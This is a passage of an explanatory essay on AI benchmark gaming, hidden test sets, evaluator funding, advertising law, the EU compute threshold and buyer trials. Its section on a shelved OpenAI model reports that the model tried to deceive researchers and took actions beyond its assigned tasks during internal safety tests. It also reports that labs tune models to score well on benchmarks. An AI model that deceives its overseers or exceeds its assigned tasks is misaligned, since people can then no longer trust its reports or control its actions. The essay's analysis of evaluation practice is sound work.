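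An audit trail resembles the full disclosure report that database companies have had to publish since 1989. Ganhotra's essay is dated 15 November 2026, so it has had little time to change anything, but labs had already begun to disclose a little. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk on the model's SWE-Bench Pro score and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still published the scores. Amplifier makers disclosed their test conditions on specification sheets, but shoppers kept comparing the headline figure.

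Ganhotra wants the norm to cover companies' internal tests too, since outsiders can't check those. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other labs' models and didn't describe the tasks. He also faults OpenAI for publishing the findings of its audits of the two SWE-bench tests without its verdict on each task.

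### Hidden tests

An independent tester can run every model the same way and keep the questions secret, so that no lab trains on them by accident. George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, the founders of Artificial Analysis, explain in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that they began running tests themselves because each lab prompted its models differently. Hill-Smith gives the example of Google, which used an unusual prompting method to report that Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 on the MMLU exam.

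Artificial Analysis has increasingly relied on hidden test material for its index. In September 2026 it added private test sets "to prevent gaming" and dropped a science exam that the best models had nearly mastered (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It made a larger revision on 27 October. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), 60% of the new index depends on tests with private questions or held-out answers.

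After the revision, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader, compared with three points in the previous version. Harder questions probably explain much of the change. If open models had been relying on contaminated public tests, the gap would probably be widest on hidden tests. Instead, it was widest on two tests from the public 40%, HLE-Diamond (31 points) and a new set of scientific research tasks (29 points), and was 27 points on a hidden set of physics questions. Because the scores changed on 27 October without any change to the models, the revision also offers a chance to test whether buyers follow rank.

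The revised index also penalizes some shortcuts a model could take. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for an office-automation task if the model breaks something it should have left alone, and none for a coding task if the change fails any essential check. The EU used the same approach for vacuum cleaners when it capped their wattage and set minimum standards for dust pick-up.

Keeping a test's questions secret makes it harder to audit. OpenAI's engineers could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because anyone could read them. With a hidden test, customers have to trust that it is sound. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this by publishing samples, including a public version of its factual test that it adjusted to give about the same scores as the private one. Hidden questions also aren't entirely secret, since a tester has to send them to the lab's servers to get a closed model's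 answers.

Hidden tests also tend to be small because they are expensive to write. The new coding test has 132 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times. Chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about 2.5 points, or more if the three attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%, followed by three models at 42%, so luck may account for part of that lead.

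Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that labs have a much clearer way to raise scores than anyone has to create meaningful tests of the best models. Hill-Smith agrees that the only remedy is to keep building new tests. He points out that models have become exceptional at competition mathematics, but that this skill helps only somewhat with the work people want done. Braganza's "proxy treadmill" describes the same process.

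Publishing the price beside the score lets buyers compare cost as well as performance, as the DebitCredit test did for databases. Opus 5.5 had the top score on the October index, 58, at an average cost of $10.04 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. At its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task but scored 35, so customers get the headline score only by paying about ten times as much.

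### Who pays the testers

The testers differ in their funding and in what they get from the labs.

| Tester | Who pays | What AI labs provide |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Companies that buy its reports and private tests, including AI companies | Private access to some models |
| Epoch AI | Mostly donors, plus paid projects, some for AI labs | Fees for those projects |
| METR | Donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Free use of models, and sometimes access to internal ones |
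| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Early access to models when a lab agrees |

AI companies pay Artificial Analysis for private testing, though Hill-Smith says that "no one pays to be on the website." A lab could in principle give the firm access to a better model than the public gets, so the firm opens accounts that the labs can't trace to it and repeats its tests there. Ars Technica similarly tested Samsung's phone by running a benchmark under another name. According to Hill-Smith, no lab has objected, because each one wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat either. Database companies accepted a referee for the same reason.

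Epoch AI, a nonprofit, lists its larger donors and clients. Its *Funders* shows almost $46 million since 2023 from one donor, Coefficient Giving, half of it in October 2026. Its work for OpenAI included developing FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems used to compare OpenAI's models with others. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also been clients. Epoch AI requires full editorial independence, but it invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks.

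METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it depends on the companies for access, and the terms of that access affect what it can publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but each could remove its own confidential information and could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR writes that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

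That last choice keeps METR's report out of the competition for rank, but it also prevents customers from using the report to choose between labs. The council that governed database tests had more power because its members had agreed to its rules in advance.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, who created it as prime minister, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework." In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it feared the model could exploit security flaws. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

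But the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, though they judge it highly effective so far. In late September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would submit its new models for testing. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The US government had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A tester that relies on voluntary cooperation can therefore lose its access within weeks for reasons unrelated to its work.

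### Advertising law

The FTC can act against a false claim about an AI product without writing a new rule. In April 2025 it accused Workado of exaggerating how accurately its software detected AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy. Independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Reaches Settlement Over Generative AI Detection Claims*, and the FTC said the product "did no better than a coin toss." The agency alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the model to work only on academic writing, despite claiming to have used a wide range of material.

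Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*). Under the order, Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work at the time it makes the claim, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the settlement. Unlike the Amplifier Rule, the order doesn't prescribe a test. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advises companies that the standard of evidence for AI performance is still developing and will probably involve information about how they trained and tested their models.

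The case is a poor guide to how the law would treat a leading lab's benchmark score. Workado's customers got results far from the 98% it claimed. A lab that reports 99.9% on a set of puzzles usually got 99.9%, using a harness and effort setting it chose. To show deception, the FTC would have to argue that customers took the score to mean something broader. A duty to keep evidence from the day of the claim would be easier to apply. It would at least help explain changes like those Forlini found in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra.

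### A number written into law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's maker must notify the regulator, test the model, work to reduce the risks and report serious incidents. By the formula used earlier for training compute, a lab that followed DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would reach the threshold with about 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. The threshold is four times the computing that Google used to train PaLM in 2022.

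Labs may exceed the threshold, unlike the 900-watt limit on vacuum cleaners, but they take on more duties if they do. This reverses the usual incentive, since buyers tend to reward a bigger headline number. Japanese carmakers kept their listed horsepower under a ceiling that some of their engines exceeded. An AI lab might similarly stay below the threshold by training slightly less, or by counting its computing in a way that keeps the total down. To limit the second tactic, the law's preamble includes the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. Labs rarely publish these totals, so outsiders can't easily see whether reported figures cluster just below the threshold.

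The law also requires makers of these models to document their evaluation methods, results and known limitations for the regulator. This resembles Ganhotra's audit trail, but the documentation goes to officials, so a customer comparing two launch posts may never see it.

Training compute is itself a proxy for capability, and it is becoming a less reliable one. With the same training compute, Opus 5.5 scored 35 or 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, depending on how much compute it used to answer. Epoch AI also notes that a rule based on a training-compute threshold will cover more and more developers unless officials raise the threshold.

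### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model that might have improved its position in the rankings. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October and was meant to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026).

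OpenAI had set itself stricter standards that summer. Its *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some training after an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a longer delay for some larger training runs. One of those runs restarted on 28 August. Astra models also had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before OpenAI's staff could use them, according to the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

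The decision shows that a lab will sometimes give up a launch during a close race. A month later, GPT-6 Astra stood at 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point behind Opus 5.5. Its successor, which people expected to be a major improvement, might well have taken first place. In the two-firm example, a company that holds back alone loses sales to its rival, and OpenAI had little reason to expect Anthropic to hold back too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had just insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, while both companies were preparing to go public.

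The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of sales. Astra was meant for customers who would leave it to work alone, and a model that lies about its work and goes beyond its instructions is a bad product for them. An ordinary company might withhold a faulty product for the same reason, and a scandal just before a share sale would have been expensive. OpenAI also kept selling cheaper models from the same series, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the episode set it back by perhaps six weeks.

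The closest hardware precedent is General Motors' limit on horsepower, which the company set for itself and could change at any time. OpenAI likewise chose the tests and the passing mark, so an outsider can't tell how close other released models came to failing. An alignment test that decides whether a model is released can also become a target. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes, the result is less useful for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere.

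### Whether buyers can judge for themselves

A customer can try an AI model for a few dollars before relying on it, unlike the buyer of a sealed computer, and so may need less help than these remedies assume. Many companies already draw up a shortlist and then run their own trials. For a short task whose result the customer can judge, such as drafting a letter, a trial is better evidence than any leaderboard. If most work were like that, a lab that tuned its models for benchmarks would lose customers within weeks, and no regulator would need to intervene.

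Labs increasingly sell models for work that takes much longer to check. AA-Briefcase, one of the tests in Artificial Analysis' index, has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks and involving thousands of files, including spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts. A model may take up to 500 steps on one task. To check the resulting analysis, a manager might have to redo much of it. Artificial Analysis uses panels of AI models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to grade the work, partly so that no company's model judges alone.

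Trials also need many tasks to detect a small difference. To distinguish reliably between a model that succeeds 46% of the time and one that succeeds 42%, a company would need to give each about 2,400 separate tasks. At the average costs Artificial Analysis reports for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, this would cost about $39,000, not including checking the work. Giving both models the same tasks would somewhat reduce the number needed. The UK institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The warning concerned cyberattacks, but a company with a small budget could misjudge a model's usefulness in the same way.

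A buyer who can't tell two models apart after a fair trial may not lose much by picking either. Rare failures are a stronger reason for outside testing. If a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 1,000, a trial of 100 tasks has only about a 10% chance of catching it. A company that then gave the model 10,000 tasks a year would see the failure about ten times a year.
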